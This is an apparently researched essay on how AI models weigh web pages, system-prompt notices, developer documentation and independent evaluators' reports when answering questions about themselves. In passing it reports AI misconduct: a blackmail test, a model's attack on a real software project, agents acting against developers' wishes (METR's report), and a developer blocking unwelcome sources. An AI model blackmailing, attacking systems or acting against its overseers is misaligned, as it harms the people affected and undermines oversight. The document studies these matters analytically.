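This recovers the true failure rate of 10%. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so counting each failure page as one ninth of a page would give the same result.

Nobody has measured the combined selection ratio for pages about AI models, and the estimated failure rate depends heavily on it. If the true ratio is 9 but the system assumes 2, it will estimate a failure rate of 33%. If it assumes 20, it will estimate about 5%. Ten pages are also a small sample. Even with the correct ratio, a search that returned three failure pages among ten would give an estimate of about 5%, and one that returned seven would give 21%. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of episodes that nobody writes about.

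Practical methods weight pages by reliability or independence, without estimating selection. Weighting by reliability mainly helps against false reports, while weighting by independence helps against the part of over-representation that comes from copying.

### Labelling pages by credibility

The simplest method multiplies a page's relevance to the question by a fixed score for its type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses hand-set scores for health information: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-written text.

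They tested this on 120 documents and 10 queries. Relevant pages rose from 48% to 72% of the top five results, but the misleading pages they had planted fell only from 32% to 28%, and on two queries their share doubled. The scores also suit some subjects better than others. If a developer's price list counts as an organisation's report, a news story about the price would outrank it whenever both matched the question equally well.

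A system can also show the label to the model. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call this credibility-aware generation. They found that the models of the time made little use of such labels, so they trained three open models to use them. To build the training data, they took existing sets of questions and documents and had a retriever grade each document or sentence as high, medium or low by relevance. GPT-3.5, given the correct answers, then wrote explanations that took the labels into account. This produced about 15,000 training examples.

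For the tests, they combined three factors, each on a three-level scale:

credibility = min(relevance − penalty for age, source reliability)

The minimum ensures that a recent, relevant page from an unreliable site still gets a low label. The age penalty would help with outdated reports, such as articles about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but it would also mark down old pages that are still correct.

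One of the seven test sets had 480 news-quiz questions, and three quarters of the supplied pages were fake articles. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model answered 20% correctly without labels, 32% with labels and 61% after training. On 321 questions whose answers change over time, it scored 60%, 68% and 84%. Pan and colleagues also report that labelling doubtful pages worked better than discarding them, but they compared their own trained model with untrained ones, so the training may explain part of the difference.

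In the fake-news test, the researchers knew which articles were fake, so their labels were correct. The results show that a trained model can use correct labels, but someone still has to supply them. Asking a model to label the sources may not help much. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), when a model first rated the trustworthiness of its documents, its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

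### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, replaced hand-made labels with a vote. Their reliability-aware retrieval works like this:

1. For each of a set of factual questions, the model answers separately from each source's documents, or replies "I don't know".
2. All sources start with equal weight, and the answer with the most total weight wins.
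3. Each source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
4. With N sources, each source's new weight is N × w − 1. The process repeats from step 2 until the weights settle.

In one of their examples, the question is when a television series returned. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The two that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The one that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer won, and it was correct.

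Most of the tests used simulated sources with known error rates, built from three collections of questions. The method beat both ordinary retrieval and an unweighted vote. Hwang and colleagues also tested it on real claims. For one politician, fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of the claims true, and the method estimated 17.5%. For an account that posts breaking news on X, the true figure was 73.8% and the estimate was 66.0%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the larger error to a shortage of other pages about recent events. There would be a similar shortage of pages about a newly released AI model.

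Copies are a more serious problem for this method. If five of six sites rewrite the same mistaken story, the mistake wins the vote, and the method then gives the copiers more weight and the one accurate site less. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes DEPEN, a 2009 model, as the first of its kind to reduce a source's vote when that source seems to copy another. The main clue is shared errors because, as *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains, independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistakes.

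*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this clue fails when the copied source is accurate. This is usually the case with over-representation, because accurate retellings of a real incident share no errors.

### Counting ten pages

Suppose a model searches for its own name and retrieves ten pages. Seven report the same incident, two are its developer's documents, and one is an independent evaluation. The incident's share of the evidence depends on what the system counts.

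| What counts as one item | Incident | Developer | Evaluation | Incident's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each page | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Each event or separate document | 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Each original source, if all seven reports copy one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Each original source, if two reporters investigated separately | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The right count depends on the user's question. If the user asks whether the incident happened, a second independent investigation is valuable evidence, and grouping pages by event would discard it. If the user asks how often such things happen, the incident counts once, however many reporters confirm it.

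None of these shares is a failure rate. If the evaluation found the same failure in 3 of 10,000 sessions (an invented figure), an answer about how often the failure occurs should rely mainly on that number. The incident would add only that the failure also occurs outside tests.

Reports can also be partly dependent, for example when several journalists start from one press release but each make their own calls. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for this case. If the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and any two have correlation ρ, the sources are worth

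k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Seven reports are worth seven if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only 1.75, so agreement among many partly dependent reports is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### How systems find copies

The usual way to detect duplicates is to compare runs of words. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) divided the first 2,000 characters of each news article into overlapping runs of five words. It counted two articles from different outlets as copies if the runs they shared made up at least about 60% of all the runs in either. Among 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, this method matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample left out most of the collection, and therefore many of the matching articles.

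In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from news agencies and 40 from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login notices. Once the researchers stripped out the boilerplate, 97% of the remaining matches were genuine.

The program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints. If six of the seven incident pages were reprints of the seventh, and its misses were independent of each other, the program would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.92⁶) of treating at least one copy as a new source. It recognised none of the articles that language models had reworded.

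To catch those, Metales and colleagues compared names, dates, numbers and quotations:

novelty = items found only in the later report / all items in the later report

The later report in a pair counted as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. This threshold caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model had written them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which human journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. Most human retellings of an AI incident would therefore pass as separate evidence.

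A better program could narrow this gap but not close it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves that it isn't always possible to tell from text alone which pages share an origin, since the same words could appear whether or not one site had copied another. The paper also measures how grouping mistakes affect four small open models when the words of the evidence stay the same. Splitting one source's text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging four sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

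### How copies affect a model's answer

Metales and colleagues asked models to judge false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge of them. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. The small Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report, so removing copies could make little difference.

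Telling a model that several reports share a source can make it too sceptical. When a note explained that three reports came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims but also rejected all the true ones. After a single report without a note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims.

Removing the copies worked better. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. Its acceptance of false claims fell from about 60% to 9% when the copies were verbatim, and to 14% when they were rewrites. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. But phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims when the rewrites included invented details.

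Repetition can also outweigh source credibility in a model's answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from different kinds of source. Most preferred governments and newspapers to individuals, but when a social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's. When that version appeared once but was attributed to two users, the models still preferred the government's. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

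The strongest models can weigh dependent reports well if they know how dependent the reports are. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them how strongly reports from the same source were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as probability theory requires. Telling both models to count each source once made them less accurate when the reports' errors were independent. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, and the same instruction helped it. For the best models, then, the main difficulty is finding out which pages depend on which, because web pages rarely provide that information.

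Search assistants often miss such dependence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had all passed an accuracy check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that came from the same original source.

The team then trained a small model to grade answers through a sequence of up to six checks, including whether the cited pages had independent origins and whether the answer acknowledged conflicts. The grader gave the right score to 83.9% of 1,160 test answers. After another model trained on these grades, its average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a seven-point scale. The scale measures how well an answer uses its sources, not whether the answer is true.

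None of these studies tested its method on questions about the model itself. The invented people in the Metales experiment are perhaps the closest substitute, since a new model has as little information about its own reception as it has about them. But models have general expectations about their own conduct, and these are mostly too favourable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer that was already plausible to them. A falsely reassuring page could therefore be harder to correct for than a falsely damaging one.

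### Objections to reweighting

A system that gave less weight to negative pages because people share them more would hide true warnings. Suppose the independent evaluation among the ten pages is also critical, and the system counts every negative page as one ninth of a page. The seven incident reports together count as 0.78 of a page and the evaluation as 0.11, while the developer's two documents keep their full weight and make up 69% of the total. The same rule would discount the UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos 5, which is some of the best evidence about that model's conduct.

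Inverse-probability weighting accounts for tone when tone affects selection, but it needs a measured ratio, and it corrects only estimates of how common something is. Whether a particular incident happened doesn't depend on how popular reports of it were. Until somebody measures the ratio, weights should reflect reliability and independence, not tone. Even with those weights, a system could mistakenly hide a warning by merging reports of seven similar incidents into one.

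Another objection is that reliability scores favour large outlets, which may share the same idea of what counts as news. An outlet that published only true stories about AI failures would earn a perfect score for accuracy, even though its coverage was unrepresentative. Moving weight from forums to newspapers might even make the evidence about some models more negative. In the samples described earlier, Reddit posts from late 2025 about Anthropic's models were less often negative than North American news articles about AI, while posts about OpenAI's models were more often negative than those articles. These samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but they show that favouring established news doesn't reliably remove negativity.

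Schuster and colleagues also warn that marginalised individuals are more credible than institutions on some subjects, and that institutions can drown them out. A programmer who runs a model a thousand times and blogs the results may know more about its failure rate than a newspaper reporter who describes one conversation. A score based only on the type of site would miss this, so the system also needs to consider how the writer obtained the evidence.

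The developer's own pages normally settle product facts, but they deserve less weight on the model's conduct. The developer has the best records of that conduct, but it also has an interest in how the model looks, and it chooses what to publish. An admission that its model misbehaved deserves more trust than a general assurance that the model is safe, because the company has little reason to invent the misconduct. If the developer and an outside evaluator disagree, the system doesn't have to choose between them. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) proposes a way of combining sources that turns unresolved disagreement into uncertainty in the answer.

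Grouping by origin can also put a developer's document and its critics' articles in the same group. Most coverage of the blackmail test goes back to Anthropic's system card. Metales and colleagues keep the earliest report in each group, which here would be the card. The model would read that the researchers had removed the ethical options, a detail missing from the headlines. But it would have only Anthropic's account of its own model and would miss anything that reporters or outside critics had added. Liu, Zhou and Wang avoid this by deleting repeated passages, keeping those that add information, and presenting the group to the model as one record.

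## Curated documentation that tells a model about itself

Source weighting works only with pages that already exist, but a developer can also write an account of the model and make sure the model reads it. The developer can put the facts in the system prompt, tell the model to search official pages first, or include the account in training. All three have a weakness when the question is about the model's conduct, because the developer is describing its own product.

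### The Claude Opus 5 prompt

Anthropic has published three versions of its system prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The November version lists five current models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) and identifies Opus 5 as the one in use. Anthropic also tells Claude that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message that gave a different model name may have been correct.

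The notice about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls is the same in all three versions and includes the dates. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic also tells Claude to treat the controls like any other political topic, not share its opinions, and direct the user to Anthropic's statement for more. If Claude can't search for newer information, it should suggest that the user check Anthropic's site.

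Willison (2026) sees the notice as a way to keep Claude from giving wrong answers about the export controls. Without it, Claude would probably give no answer when search is off, because the same prompt tells it not to confirm or deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify. As far as we know, Grok had no such notice in August 2025, when it called reports of its suspension "likely misinformation".

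The notice is about 140 words long, or roughly 200 tokens. Processing it would cost a fifth of a cent at Fable 5's list price.

The notice is so short that it has to leave things out. The Free Press Journal reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users a few days before it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". These omissions don't obviously flatter Anthropic, but a user wondering why Americans also lost access would not find the reason in the notice.

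### How the prompt went stale

Willison was already using Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026), but the published Opus 5 prompt listed Fable 5 as the current Fable model until the update of 30 October, more than eight weeks later. A model relying on that list in early October would have given an outdated answer to a user who asked which Claude models were the newest. Anthropic does warn Claude in the prompt that details may have changed.

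Another passage in the Opus 5 prompt contains an inaccurate quotation. Fable's safety filters pass some requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to a different Claude model. The prompt explains this and supplies a quotation from Anthropic's launch post that Claude may cite to confused users. The quotation names Claude Opus 5 as the substitute model, but the original post named Claude Opus 4.8. Somebody evidently updated the name inside the quotation marks. The new name is probably correct for the current arrangement, but a user who looked up the post would find that Claude had misquoted it.

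The quotation also includes Anthropic's early figure that the filters act in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The November prompt also applies the passage to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and still calls the arrangement "very recent" five months after the launch.

Anthropic could fix all of these errors in minutes. But an error in a system prompt reaches every conversation that uses the prompt, while a bad web page affects only the conversations in which a model retrieves it.

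### What Anthropic doesn't publish

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, "used in some chats with web search turned off". It does not publish the versions used when search is on, so outsiders can't see what Anthropic tells Claude when Claude can read about itself on the web. Those versions may well contain the same suspension notice, since the notice includes advice on what to do "when it can search", but this is a guess.

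The updates also don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A customer-service assistant built on Opus 5 would have no information about the suspension unless the company behind it wrote its own notice or let the assistant search.

The published prompt omits other instructions too. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt doesn't mention, the model described detailed rules for using it. It said the rules came from separate blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on, including one for web search guidelines. A model's account of its own instructions needs checking, but Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished. In an earlier post about Claude Opus 4.7, Willison noted that the published prompts also omit the tool descriptions.

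xAI has had a similar problem. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the company quoted a line of the system prompt that it partly blamed for them. Willison could not find that line anywhere in the history of prompts xAI had published.

Partial publication is still useful. Anthropic keeps dated versions of the prompt, so anyone can see that between October and November it removed "LLM R&D" (research and development on language models) from the list of areas in which Fable has additional safety measures, without giving a reason in the prompt.

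### Official pages first

A longer account can stay on the web if the model is told where to find it. Willison (2025), in *claude_code_docs_map.md*, captured such an instruction from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When a user asks what Claude Code can do, or asks in the second person ("are you able..."), the model should fetch an index of the official documentation and read the relevant pages. When Willison asked why a custom command had not run, Claude Code fetched the index and two more pages, and found the mistake in Willison's settings. Willison complained that ChatGPT and Claude's chat app did not do the same, and called it "infuriating" that such tools answer questions about themselves so badly.

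OpenAI offers programmers something similar. *Docs MCP* describes a service that lets a coding agent search OpenAI's documentation, along with a "skill", a packaged set of instructions. The skill tells the agent to use this service first for questions about OpenAI and to fall back on official OpenAI websites. A copy of the skill on another site covers questions about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so an agent running in Codex would be reading about itself. These are developer tools, and ChatGPT's instructions may differ.

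Google's version is a skill for programming with its Gemini models. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) explains that Google's models "don't know about themselves when they're trained". The skill lists the current models and links to the documentation. In July 2025, xAI instead told Grok to distrust outside sources about itself.

| Product | Questions covered | Where the developer sends the model |
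|---|---|---|
| Claude app, search off (November 2026) | Anthropic's products | The system prompt, with links to Anthropic's sites for the user |
| Claude Code (October 2025) | Claude Code, including "can you" questions | Official documentation |
| OpenAI's documentation skill | OpenAI's products, including Codex | Official documentation, then official websites |
| Google's Gemini skill | Programming with Gemini | The skill's summary, then official documentation |
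| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Identity, behaviour and preferences | The model's own knowledge |

None of these instructions sends the model to an outside evaluator. Willison ran a script over every Claude system prompt on record and found that every web address in them belonged to Anthropic until Fable 5.1, whose prompt included three sites about drug safety.

Limiting searches to official sites is sensible for prices and features, but it works less well for conduct because it excludes independent critics as well as rumours. If a user asked about Claude and blackmail, the search would find Anthropic's system card, which explains the test better than the headlines did. If the user asked about Claude Mythos 5's conduct in July 2026, the search could find Anthropic's own assessment but would miss the UK AI Security Institute's report.

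Developers have also made official pages easier for models to read. On both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation sites, adding ".md" to a page's address returns the page as Markdown, a plain text format. OpenAI also publishes an index for models in a file called llms.txt. Of the three files that Claude Code fetched for Willison, two were Markdown files of 25.9 and 9.4 kilobytes, and the other was an ordinary web page of 2.2 megabytes. The pages had different content, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests how much space a model can save by reading Markdown.

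System cards are the official documents most likely to correct the impression left by a failure that is over-represented online, because they report how often a model did something in a test. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and cybersecurity, and concludes overall that catastrophic risks from releasing the model remain low. A user who wants to know whether the model often deletes files needs a different kind of test, which is available only if someone thought to run it.

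### Documents used in training

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is both a public document and training material. In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it wrote the text primarily for Claude, partly to give the model information about its situation. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including examples that help later models learn its contents.

The announcement calls sophisticated AIs "a genuinely new kind of entity" and says that questions about their nature go to the edge of existing science and philosophy. A model that accepted this idea would have a reason not to treat a film about a murderous computer, or a news story about an older chatbot, as a description of itself. The announcement doesn't address whether the constitution has this effect on what Claude believes after reading the web.

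Anthropic acknowledges that training may fall short of the constitution, and asks readers to keep the "gap between intention and reality in mind". A model that relied on the constitution to answer questions about its conduct would be describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. Models already underestimate their own harmful behaviour, and the constitution could lead them to underestimate it further. But training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, made one Claude model blackmail less often. If training improves a model's conduct, a favourable description of it becomes more accurate.

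Some trained models distinguished between "Claude" and "you", which may matter for system prompts too. The published Opus 5 prompt refers to Claude in the third person throughout, so its facts improve the model's description of itself only if the model takes "Claude" to mean itself. The Claude Code instruction is safer because it explicitly covers questions addressed to "you".

### What has been measured

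Google has measured something close to the effect of documentation on self-description. Schmid and McDonald gave Gemini models 117 requests to write code that uses Gemini, with and without the Gemini API Agent Skill. A model failed if its code used one of Google's outdated software libraries. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that the skill raised the pass rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 28.2% (33 tasks) to 96.6% (113 tasks).

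The large improvement shows that a short official document can override outdated knowledge from training, although the older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less. But the test was about code and had a narrow criterion for passing. It didn't include questions about the models' own behaviour or critical news articles that conflicted with the official account. Google also designed and ran the test of its own tool.

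Later results suggest that the benefit shrinks as training improves. According to Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed more than 70% of the time without the skill, thanks to newer training data and further training. It still needed the skill to reach 90%. The speaker also reported that removing unnecessary text from the skill improved or maintained the results of nearly all the models. A developer who adds a paragraph for each new controversy might therefore make the whole document less useful.

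The skill can also go stale. Users have to update it themselves and get no automatic warning when their copy is out of date. Schmid and McDonald worry that outdated copies could end up "doing more harm than good".

The closest evidence on conduct is still Blandfort and Pawar's experiment with records of measured behaviour. A developer's notice is usually a few sentences of prose, and it may not work as well as such a record.

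### The developer's interest

Kevin Roose changed what chatbots said about him with text on his own website. A developer is in a much stronger position, since it writes the instructions that the model reads before every conversation and can also influence what the model reads on the web. VentureBeat reported criticism of xAI's Grok 3 for blocking sources that named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as top spreaders of misinformation. Such blocking would have kept true but unwelcome reports about the company's owner from the model.

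Developers more often shape an account by choosing what to include. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 includes comments from customers who had tried the model early, which Anthropic describes as "a selection". The November prompt for Opus 5 has a notice about the export controls but none about Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, although Anthropic had published its assessment of that incident in October. Claude would have to rely on the rule about neither confirming nor denying if it were asked about the incident with search off.

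The omission may have an innocent explanation. Far more users probably noticed that two models had disappeared than read about a security test, and a prompt that covered every incident would be very long. Anthropic also disclosed the attack elsewhere, in harsh terms. But Anthropic alone decided that the suspension deserved a notice and the attack did not, and users can't tell whether it left the attack out to save space or to avoid embarrassment.

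Willison guards against this sort of influence by using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to summarise the changes between versions of Claude's prompts. This is partly because of cost, but mainly because "I don't trust Claude to summarize its own system prompts", since text from those prompts might affect its opinions. Luna listed five changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, including one that a company might prefer not to advertise: Anthropic had dropped rules against inviting users to keep talking.

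The separation isn't complete, because Claude Fable 5.1 built the system and wrote Luna's instructions, including which kinds of change to treat as interesting. Willison didn't report comparing Luna's summaries with Claude's, so the worry about bias is reasonable but untested here.

### Evaluators' reports

Outside evaluators have less at stake than the developer, and some now have access to much of the same information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish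 their conclusions.

Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI described similar terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

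The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

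An earlier report lost much less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The evaluators stated that no redacted information was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The two reports' subjects are too different for the comparison to show that closer access leads to more secrecy, though an evaluator who sees more confidential material will have more to leave out.

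Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

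The last point matters more for regulation than for documentation, because an evaluator can describe a company's models accurately without the power to stop the company. The social ties matter for both, because they could affect which findings an evaluator emphasises. Even so, METR's account of Claude would come from people who don't sell Claude, and METR has told readers where evidence is missing. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful to a model reading about itself, because other researchers could check the rates.

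Evaluators' reports also answer only some of the questions users ask. For the February to March report, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which may not be the models the public uses. A public model could mistake the report for a description of itself, as it could with an article about its predecessor. If it summarised METR's November conclusions without mentioning the redactions, users could not tell how much of the evidence was missing.
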